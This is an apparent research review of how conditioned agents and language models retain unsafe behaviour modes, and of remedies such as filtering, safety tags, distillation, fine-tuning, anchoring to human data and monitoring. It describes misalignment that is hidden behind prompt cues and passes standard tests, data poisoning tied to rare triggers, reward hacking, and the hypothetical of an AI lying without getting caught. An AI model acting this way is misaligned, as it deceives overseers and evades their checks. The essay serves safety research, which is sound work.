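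Later fine-tuning can bring a mode back more permanently. If the two moments of tailgating appeared as training examples under the low-cost request, an ideal reweighting would give the same 79%, and the change would outlast the trip. Even fine-tuning for a harmless purpose carries some risk. *LexiSafe* (2026) describes a method that first trains an agent for safety and then fine-tunes the same network for reward, assuming the network has kept what it learned about safety. The method keeps the agent close to the recorded behaviour throughout, but this gives limited protection if the recordings include unsafe trips. In the example, an agent could drift from 0.6% back to 10% while doing only what the recordings contain.

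Someone who controls part of the training data could also deliberately tie an unsafe mode to a rare cue, and ordinary tests might then miss it.

### Language models trained on labelled text

Language models can learn from labelled text much as a decision transformer learns from returns. In 2023, Tomasz Korbak and colleagues marked segments of pretraining text as good or bad, so that a user could later request the good kind. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reduced undesirable text, including in response to prompts designed to provoke the model, while preserving performance on other tasks.

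Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, scattered a warning tag through harmful passages. When their model writes, a search program compares several continuations and discards the half in which the tag is most likely to come next. The tag therefore works as a detector, whereas a decision transformer's target is an instruction. They then fine-tuned their models on harmless mathematics problems and measured how often harmful requests succeeded. The rate was about 8% when the tags were present from pretraining and about 30% when they appeared only during later instruction training. A label seems to work better if the network learns it together with the behaviour it marks.

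The best time to introduce tags depends on how the model will use them. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared introducing the tags and other safety material at the start of pretraining, after 20% of it, and after 60%. Introducing them at the start gave the best results with the tag-based search and the clearest internal separation between safe and harmful text. A later start usually worked better with ordinary text generation, and it also made the tag-based search more resistant to strings of characters optimised to break it.

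The rest of the prompt can weaken a label's effect. Castillo and colleagues point out that a model without labels has to infer the kind of text, such as an encyclopedia or an internet forum, from the words so far. Its prediction is again the mixture of modes, but whoever writes the text controls the weights, so a few sentences in the style of a forum can move the model into a forum mode.

One model with 3 billion parameters was trained to receive a description of the upcoming text through a separate channel that the text cannot overwrite. The channel carries 844 kinds of features, so users can request far more than good or bad text. In one test, an attacker program added text designed to make the model drop a requested concept. The model kept 88% to 92% of the concept's strength, while two stronger models that received the request in their prompts kept 19% to 26%. A third model, specially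 trained on such requests, kept 85%, but this fell to about 40% or less when the attackers could optimise artificial tokens directly. The model with the separate channel kept 81% in that harder test.

This protection has two gaps. Attacks that changed the network's internal activity weakened the control much as they did in other models. If nobody supplies the features, the model predicts them from the text so far, so the text regains some influence. The tests concerned requested topics, so they do not measure how well the channel would suppress a harmful mode.

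### What each remedy leaves behind

| Remedy | What it requires | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the data | Reliable labels and training from the start | Lucky or mislabelled unsafe episodes |
| Fixing the signal | Control over the input | The whole unsafe mode |
| Copying one mode into a new network | A good version of that mode and a second training run | The faults of that version |
| Further training | New examples of good behaviour | Often the unsafe mode, behind a cue |

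Filtering works well for robots if safe recordings are plentiful. When Liu and colleagues removed the episodes with high rewards and excessive costs, standard methods that ignore cost produced much safer agents. But an agent trained only on safe data may not learn the boundary between safe and unsafe states. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, note that safety methods usually learn this boundary from many unsafe examples. When the data contained few or no such examples, they had to create artificial ones, using a learned simulator and information from a language model about which states are unsafe.

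Filtering training data can make language models less safe. Maini and colleagues found that harmful requests succeeded 43.8% of the time after training on only the safest text, compared with 38.8% for the unfiltered data. Rewriting harmful passages with context, and adding refusals and moral lessons, lowered the rate to 20.0%. In Sam and colleagues' comparison, training on safe text alone also produced the least safe base model under ordinary text generation. A chatbot has to recognise harmful requests, whereas a robot that clones safe trips rarely has to recognise a request for a crash. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding documents about well-behaved AI systems improved alignment more than only removing discussion of misbehaving ones. Many of the added documents show a system considering a bad action and rejecting it.

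Labels also contain errors. Minder and colleagues checked 975 documents that a classifier had rated as severely harmful. A stronger model confirmed the rating for 2.7% and judged 61% benign, including safety data sheets and website registration records. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) finds that such errors make filtering much worse, although even weak classifiers can become good filters. In the thousand trips, swapping the cost labels of a random 10% would raise the unsafe share of the low-cost group from 0.6% to 1.8%. These errors would harm conditioning as much as filtering, since both rely on the same labels.

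The easiest remedy is for an engineer to lock the cost target at a low value so that users cannot request any other. The agent's history or later fine-tuning could still lead to unsafe behavior, and the lock fails if someone obtains the weights.

Copying a mode into a new network offers more protection. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs. It did so almost perfectly, but a little fine-tuning quickly brought its Korean back. A network with random starting weights that learned from the same outputs relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Models can therefore behave alike even when their weights differ. The approach also helped when the teacher had only suppressed its Korean,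 though how much depended on how well it had suppressed it. A variant that uses less computation partly scrambles the old weights instead of starting afresh. It matched the protection of perfect data filtering with 60% to 80% of the computation.

For an agent, engineers would run the constrained decision transformer with a low cost target and train a new network on its actions, without a target as input. The new network would inherit the 0.6% of unsafe trips and any error in meeting the target. Its behaviour after histories that never occur in the low-cost mode would also be untested. Lee and colleagues worked with text and arithmetic, so their result may not fully apply to robots.

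Further training is the usual repair, but it can leave unsafe behavior that standard tests miss. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models could pass the standard tests and still give misaligned answers to prompts with cues related to code. Mixing the two kinds of data had a similar effect. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt asked for them as a Python string. The good examples had made the model's good behavior depend on the prompt, much as a conditioned agent's good behavior depends on its cost target.

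### Keeping an unsafe mode for testing

Some researchers deliberately keep an unsafe mode because it is useful when they know about it and can control it. *Scenario Dreamer* (2025) uses *CtRL-Sim*-style drivers to challenge a self-driving car's planning program. The drivers' reward penalises collisions with that car, so a negative tilt makes collisions more likely. Testers can adjust how hostile the traffic is, and the drivers react to what the car does. *CtRL-Sim* reports that fine-tuning on another program's dangerous scenarios led to 2.1 times as many collisions at the same negative tilt. Marvi and colleagues' probing drivers serve a similar purpose during training.

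Training on examples of bad behaviour can also make that behaviour easier to suppress. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on clean web text, adding posts from 4chan, a forum with much abusive content, to some of the data. They then steered the models away from toxic language by adjusting the models' internal activity. They scored toxicity from 0 (least toxic) to 100.

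| Steering | Clean data | With 10% toxic data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Training on toxic data made the unsteered model worse, but weak steering worked better on it than strong steering did on the model trained on clean data, and did less damage to general text prediction. Li and colleagues found that toxicity had a more distinct representation in the model trained on toxic data. The benefit shrank when the toxic share of the data rose above 10%. Without steering, strings optimised to break the models succeeded at least 80% of the time against both models, so the toxic data helped only when combined with steering.

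A conditioned agent could also help to detect the behaviour it has retained. A monitor would compare how likely the observed actions are under the two requests:

$$D = \sum_t \ln \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t, \text{high cost})}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t, \text{low cost})}$$

Of the thousand trips, 140 are high-cost, so a monitor that uses the agent's actions to detect high-cost trips would start at a probability of 14%. After two actions that are each five times as likely under the high-cost request, the probability rises to 80%, perhaps before any collision. DIAYN's observer identified skills from behaviour in a similar way. No study here tests such a monitor on a constrained decision transformer, and it would work poorly on a network that mostly ignores its targets.

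Neither use requires the deployed agent to have the unsafe mode. A developer could keep the full network for simulation and monitoring, and give the cars a copy of its low-cost mode. That would remove most of the risk from a changed request, though someone would still have to guard the full network. Using a copy would not prevent harm that the cost doesn't measure. If the cost counts collisions but not how closely a car passes cyclists, the low-cost trips may include many that frighten cyclists, and the copy would learn to drive that way too.

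## Why modes learned from scratch differ from human-derived personas

Most people would expect a careful driver to give cyclists room as well as avoid collisions, but a low-cost driving mode need not do both. The argument that such modes differ in kind from personas runs as follows:

1. Human writing describes people whose traits go together, so a network that learns to predict the writing learns which traits accompany which.
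2. The modes of a from-scratch agent correspond to rewards, goals or opponents.
3. Nothing in the agent's training links those modes to honesty, malice or any other human category.
4. Fine-tuning the agent on one bad habit therefore cannot bring out others through such links.

The conclusion rules out only one way for fine-tuning to change other behaviour. Fine-tuning can still do so through the weights the modes share, as it did across the driving styles in CounterPlay's control experiments.

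### Shoggoths and masks

Marks, Lindsey and Olah cite networks that started from random weights and learned to play chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level without any human games. They write that the agency of such networks is "necessarily shoggoth-like rather than persona-like". Shoggoths are shapeless monsters from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, and a well-known cartoon shows the language model as a shoggoth wearing the friendly assistant as a mask. On that view, the network has its own, possibly alien, aims and plays the assistant only because doing so serves them.

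For a chess network, "shoggoth-like" has a milder meaning, which is only that the goal-directed behaviour does not come from a character learned in pretraining. The network has no mask to take off, and its aim, winning, is easy to understand. The word "necessarily" is justified in this sense, but almost by definition, since a network without pretraining has no such characters. This leaves open whether the network has several dispositions and whether they go together.

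Personas don't have to be human either. When Marks, Lindsey and Olah started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about a secret goal, the model continued that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example of a dangerous AI's goal. One reader of their post added that the Tooth Fairy is also a persona, though not a very complex one. But people invented these characters and chose their traits. A paperclip-maker in a story is usually clever and indifferent to human life, so a network can infer one trait from the other. The first premise therefore requires that humans described the characters, even if the characters themselves aren't human.

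### Byrnes on imitation and reward

Anthropic lists Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, among the earlier sources of the persona idea, but Byrnes draws a much darker conclusion about agents trained on reward. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, starts from the fact that random actions do not add up to impressive achievements, so a capable AI must have some way to find the right ones. Byrnes thinks only two ways work in practice. The AI may imitate skilled people, or it may want certain outcomes and search for actions that bring them about.

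An AI that imitates people is not ruthless by default, because the people it imitates mostly aren't, but an AI that searches for actions is, because it gives no weight to anything its objective leaves out. If it is rewarded for making people happy, it might drug them, and if it is penalised for lying, it might learn to lie without getting caught.

*Foom & Doom 2* explains why imitation makes such a difference. When the next letter in the pretraining text is "a", training makes the language model more likely to write "a". Observation turns directly into behaviour, and human desires and habits "come along for the ride". An agent trained on reward learns only facts from watching people. If it sees someone queue for ice cream, it learns that queueing gets you ice cream but will join the queue only if it already wants some.

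Byrnes believes that today's language models owe nearly all their competence to imitating humans. In a made-up example, a model's chance of writing a difficult proof is $10^{-50}$ with random weights, 0.1% after pretraining and 30% after post-training. Pretraining accounts for about 156 of the roughly 164 doublings in that chance. Byrnes expects the human influence to shrink as developers rely more on rewards for success.

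This argument supports the first two premises but seems to contradict the third, since "ruthless" is a human category and predicts behaviour in many situations. An agent that ignores vases will presumably ignore carpets too. But if all its modes are equally indifferent to whatever the reward omits, a broken vase is no evidence of which mode the agent is in. Byrnes's ruthlessness would therefore be a property of the whole agent, present before any fine-tuning, and narrow training would have nothing to select. It is also indifference rather than malice, so a car that gives no weight to cyclists will not try to hit them.

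Byrnes's evidence is partly the long record of agents that exploited loopholes in their rewards, such as a program that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing. This record supports the claim of indifference well, but it is weaker evidence about lying and manipulation, which require an agent that understands people. Byrnes accepts that a suitable reward could make an agent kind, as evolved social instincts do in people, but says nobody yet knows how to write such a reward.

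One commenter objected that a model might imitate how people learn and invent, including their social instincts, and so go beyond its data without becoming ruthless. Byrnes replied that language models can imitate a person before or after a month of studying a subject, but can't imitate the learning itself in a way that carries over to new subjects. Neither side has a decisive experiment showing how far imitation can go.

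### Spread without human text

If human writing supplies the links between traits, researchers should be able to trace a broad shift in a model's behaviour back to particular texts. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared four open-weight models before and after harmful fine-tuning in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. The features that grew stronger concerned sarcasm, deception, manipulation and characters used to get around safety rules. Steering a single feature caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. But fine-tuning on human-written documents related to these features did not reliably cause broad misalignment, whereas fine-tuning on pairs of instructions and answers derived from the same content did.

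The persona account can explain this, because manipulation is evidence about the Assistant when it appears in the Assistant's own answers, but not when it appears in a story about someone else. The format alone might also explain it, since the test questions look like the synthetic pairs. Either way, fine-tuning on human descriptions of bad people isn't enough by itself.

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer from random weights on artificial sequences, with no human writing. Each sequence names a task and then takes a random walk through a set of hidden steps, which the network receives only as strings of made-up tokens. The network answers by picking out certain steps, and every task has two valid answers, such as the last step of the walk or the first. The researchers arbitrarily labeled one answer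 aligned and the other misaligned.

After pretraining, the researchers trained the network to give aligned answers everywhere, then fine-tuned it to give misaligned answers for one task in one domain (a set of steps and the allowed moves between them). The misaligned answers spread to other domains. For the hardest task, the rate of misaligned answers in those other domains rose from about 7% to 15% as they increased the share of misaligned answers in pretraining from 32.5% to 100%. For the easiest task, the rate stayed between 15% and 18%. Changing the task sharply reduced the spread, even between similar domains.

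A narrow change can therefore spread in a network that has seen no human text, and the pretraining data can affect how far. But when the change spreads to another domain, the network is repeating the same habit, such as answering with the first step. The misaligned answer to a different task is a different habit, and no example showed the two together because each contained only one task. If traits need a link in the data to spread together, we would expect the spread between tasks to be weak, as it was.

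Another of their experiments shows that a trait can transfer between models without help from the meaning of the text. They trained a Llama model to match a misaligned teacher's token probabilities on correct solutions to mathematics problems. The teacher and student had started from the same weights. The student's rate of misaligned answers on unrelated questions rose from a base rate of 6.7% to 21.8%. Correct solutions contain no evidence of a malicious author, so inference about the author cannot easily explain the change. Shared starting weights can explain it, and agents trained from scratch could also share starting weights.

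### Behavioural syndromes

Dispositions can be correlated without human text, as they are in animals. Biologists call a correlation between behaviours across individuals a behavioural syndrome. *Social vocalizations indicate behavioural type in Glossophagine bats* reports a correlation of 0.67 between exploration and boldness in 43 bats. *Chronotypes-personality behavioural syndromes in wild marine fish* reports that fish that explored more were more active (a correlation of 0.65) and emerged sooner from the sand. Aggression was not correlated with any of these traits, though more aggressive fish woke later.

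Syndromes are often weaker or less stable than this. *Among-year variation in the repeatability, within- and between-individual, and phenotypic correlations* followed one natural population for eight years. Aggression and risk-taking had an average correlation of 0.32, but the correlation between aggression and the response to novelty was indistinguishable from zero and turned negative in some years. In *Personality over ontogeny in zebra finches*, more aggressive young adults were less willing to approach a new object (a correlation of −0.57), but younger and older birds showed no such link.

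Which traits vary together can also depend on conditions. *Behavioral trait (co)variances and plasticity in response to turbidity in wild zebrafish* reports that activity and boldness were linked across fish kept in clear water, while aggression and boldness rose and fell together within individual fish kept in cloudy water. The second pattern is a shared response to circumstances and does not divide the fish into types.

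Even a modest correlation could support a broad shift. In the proposed experiment with simulated drivers, one red-light violation raised the expected rate of crowding from 5.8% to 23.2% when the two kinds of recklessness had a correlation of 0.78. With a correlation of 0.32, the figure for aggression and risk-taking in the eight-year study, the rate would still rise to 13.0%.

The third premise is therefore too strong if it means that only human text can make dispositions go together. A network trained to predict the recorded movements of those bats, without labels, could predict better by inferring boldness from exploration. Syndromes still differ from personas, because a syndrome is a pattern across separate animals and becomes a repertoire only if one network learns from all of them. Exploration and boldness are also very different from persona traits such as honesty and malice.

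### Social types in multi-agent training

Reinforcement learning might produce its own lasting types of agent. *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences* (Govoni, Bartashevich and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers rarely look for them, because they usually report the best agent or an average and treat other variation as noise. Several mechanisms could make agents differ. An agent that has a bad first experience with an option may avoid it and never learn that it was unlucky. Where speed trades off against accuracy, fast, careless agents and slow, careful ones may do equally well. Among agents that meet repeatedly, consistent behaviour can be an advantage because it makes an agent predictable.

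Many multi-agent systems train one set of shared weights for all agents, which limits individuality. In earlier studies, Govoni and colleagues used evolutionary algorithms and found a range of strategies that performed equally well. Nobody has tested whether that variety would remain if each agent learned individually.

There is some direct evidence that agents can develop differences that no one designed. In *Parallel development of social preferences in fish and machines* (2023), artificial fish had identical learning algorithms and grew up in the same environment, yet some came to spend most of their time with their group while others developed weaker social preferences. The paper calls these "personality differences" but leaves boldness and novelty seeking to future work, so it is unclear whether the sociable fish shared any other traits.

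Honesty would be the most interesting case. Suppose agents could make statements, remember who had misled them and refuse to deal with those agents in any activity. Lying about food and lying about danger would then have the same consequences, so a general disposition to mislead might develop. None of these studies tried this, but such training could produce something close to a moral category without human text.

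### Values in recorded human play

Some agents learn from people without learning from text, which makes them a sharper test than either extreme. In *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* (2022), Marks argued that a decision transformer trained on human play would inherit values that its objective leaves out. If the people in the recordings never knock over a vase, the network is unlikely to do so whatever score the user requests, because nobody in the data behaves that way. (The original decision transformers of 2021 learned from other agents' recordings, so this advantage would not apply to them.)

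Marks called these arguments suggestive sketches and proposed experiments to test them. The reweighting formula supports the basic point, since conditioning on return cannot make an ideal network take an action that never appears in the data. Real networks can still do something new in an unfamiliar situation, as Marks acknowledged. The recordings also show people's values only about things they encountered. We can't tell from someone's play in a room without a baby monitor whether they would unplug one, whereas people have written about that sort of thing at length.

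An agent that only imitates people can't do much better than the best of them. Marks therefore considered the online decision transformer, which keeps training on its own episodes, and warned that it could eventually treat broken vases as normal. This might happen quickly. In an invented worst case, people broke the vase on 0.1% of their trips, and those trips were all among the fastest 5%. Asking the agent for a result in the top 5% raises the rate to 2%. If the agent then trains only on its own trips and always aims for the new top 5%, the rate rises to 40% and then to 100%.

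Marks suggested always taking half of the training data from the original human recordings. In this example, the rate after the second round would be 21% instead of 40%, but it would still reach 100% after the third. Marks expected new behaviours to appear slowly and hesitantly, leaving people time to give negative feedback. That seems more likely when a harmful shortcut only sometimes improves the score.

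### Self-play with a little human driving

Self-driving research has since tested a related idea with numbers. Cornelisse and colleagues trained cars by self-play with a very simple reward: 1 for reaching the destination, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. Nothing in this reward forbids driving backwards or on the wrong side of the road. They fitted a second network, the anchor $\tau$, to a small amount of human driving and added a penalty to the training loss:

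$$L = L_{\text{reward}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\tau(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid o)\bigr)$$

Here $o$ is what the car observes and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is large when the policy $\pi$ gives a low probability to an action the anchor would often take. Each network then drove one car while the other cars replayed recorded human journeys.

| Human driving used | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
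|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% |

Thirty minutes is 0.04% of the available recordings, and the self-play amounted to about 63 years of driving. A leading imitation method that used all 52 days of recordings had an at-fault collision rate of 1.6%. The collisions that the anchored network caused were also milder, with 2.0% changing a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 23.3% for the network without human data. However, the anchored cars left the road more often, and their at-fault collision rate in the 200 hardest scenes was still 2.1% to 2.8%.

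Videos showed the anchored cars keeping a greater distance, cutting in less and yielding at junctions. They took an average of 64 steps to finish an episode, compared with 38 for the others. There are simpler explanations for these changes than the network gaining a considerate character from half an hour of data. The anchor supplies a preference at every moment of the drive, so it can teach following distance and yielding separately. Slower driving could also account for much of the change, including the milder collisions. A better test would train the anchor only on following distance on motorways and check whether the cars also began to yield at junctions.

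*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger model of human driving as the anchor. Besides a KL penalty, the cars received a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each action. An action with a 50% probability scores −0.69, and one with a 1% probability scores −4.6. On a measure of realism, plain self-play scored 0.710, the anchored cars 0.741 and the human-driving model itself 0.766. With anchoring, the typical distance from the recorded human route fell from 12.7 to 4.1 metres. The resulting network has only about 65,000 parameters, so a fairly small network can capture a good deal of human driving style.

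In both methods, all the cars share one anchor, so they share the same human influence, much like the style that motion capture gave BFM-Zero. The anchor makes driving more human but doesn't provide several human characters to choose from. AlphaStar's human replays came closer to doing that because they supplied different openings. An anchor conditioned on the individual driver could supply similar variety for cars. If it learned from many drivers, each recorded in many situations, it could also pick up any correlations between their habits.

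### A persona that designers write

Researchers can also choose which traits go together in a language model. In Synthetic Persona Pretraining, Minder and colleagues wrote a constitution, a list of values for the persona, and had another language model write reflections that follow it. The reflections describe a persona that isn't a record of any real person. They average 53 tokens and add only about 0.55% to the training text.

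Models that saw these reflections from the start of pretraining ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values. Models that saw them only near the end ranked learning and creativity highest, as did models that never saw them. However, adding the reflections late was enough to improve resistance to prompts designed to extract harmful answers.

The experiment shows that a developer can shape the persona prior, but it cannot show that human origin is unnecessary. The reflections comment on ordinary human documents, and the model that wrote them had also learned from human text. When the new model applies truthfulness to an unfamiliar dilemma, it can draw on everything else it has read about truthful people. A small set of reflections may work so well because human writing has already supplied most of the links between a trait and the behavior that goes with it.

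### Human origin or a correlated prior

A broad shift of the Bayesian kind requires only that traits be correlated in what the network learned. A population of bats could supply these correlations, and so could a designer who samples drivers' reward weights jointly. Human origin affects which traits are correlated and whether people can guess the pattern. If a designer gave simulated drivers that ignore red lights an unusually strong preference for smooth braking, fine-tuning a network on red-light violations might make it drive more smoothly, which the human stereotype of a reckless driver would not suggest.

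Names for modes, such as "cautious", can therefore mislead. To find out what one behaviour implies about another, researchers would have to measure how the two varied together in the training population, then check whether the network had learned the connection. With a language model, they can start from what they know about people, although emergent misalignment still surprised many of them.

The difference grows in new situations. Suppose an ambulance with its siren on approaches a car from behind. A language model playing a careful driver would probably pull over, because people have often described careful drivers doing that. A driver trained in a simulator without sirens has learned only how to respond to ordinary vehicles approaching from behind. If its reward weights collisions heavily, it might move aside, brake or speed up, depending on what avoided collisions in training. To predict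 which, a researcher could list what the reward counts, find the most similar training situations and test the car in a simulation with an ambulance. Asking what a careful person would do would be a poor way to predict its response.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah expect persona-based assistants to be easier to inspect than other AI systems, because human text contains many examples of deception that researchers can use to find how a network represents it. There is no similar collection of deceptive driving in Gigaflow, but researchers could use the conditioning signal instead. They could run the same scenes with high and low collision weights, compute the equivalent of a persona vector, and steer the network with it while holding the inputs fixed. If the car only risked more collisions, the vector would represent that one weight. If the car also began to run red lights on empty roads, where no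 collision is possible, the network would have linked two behaviors that its reward scores separately.
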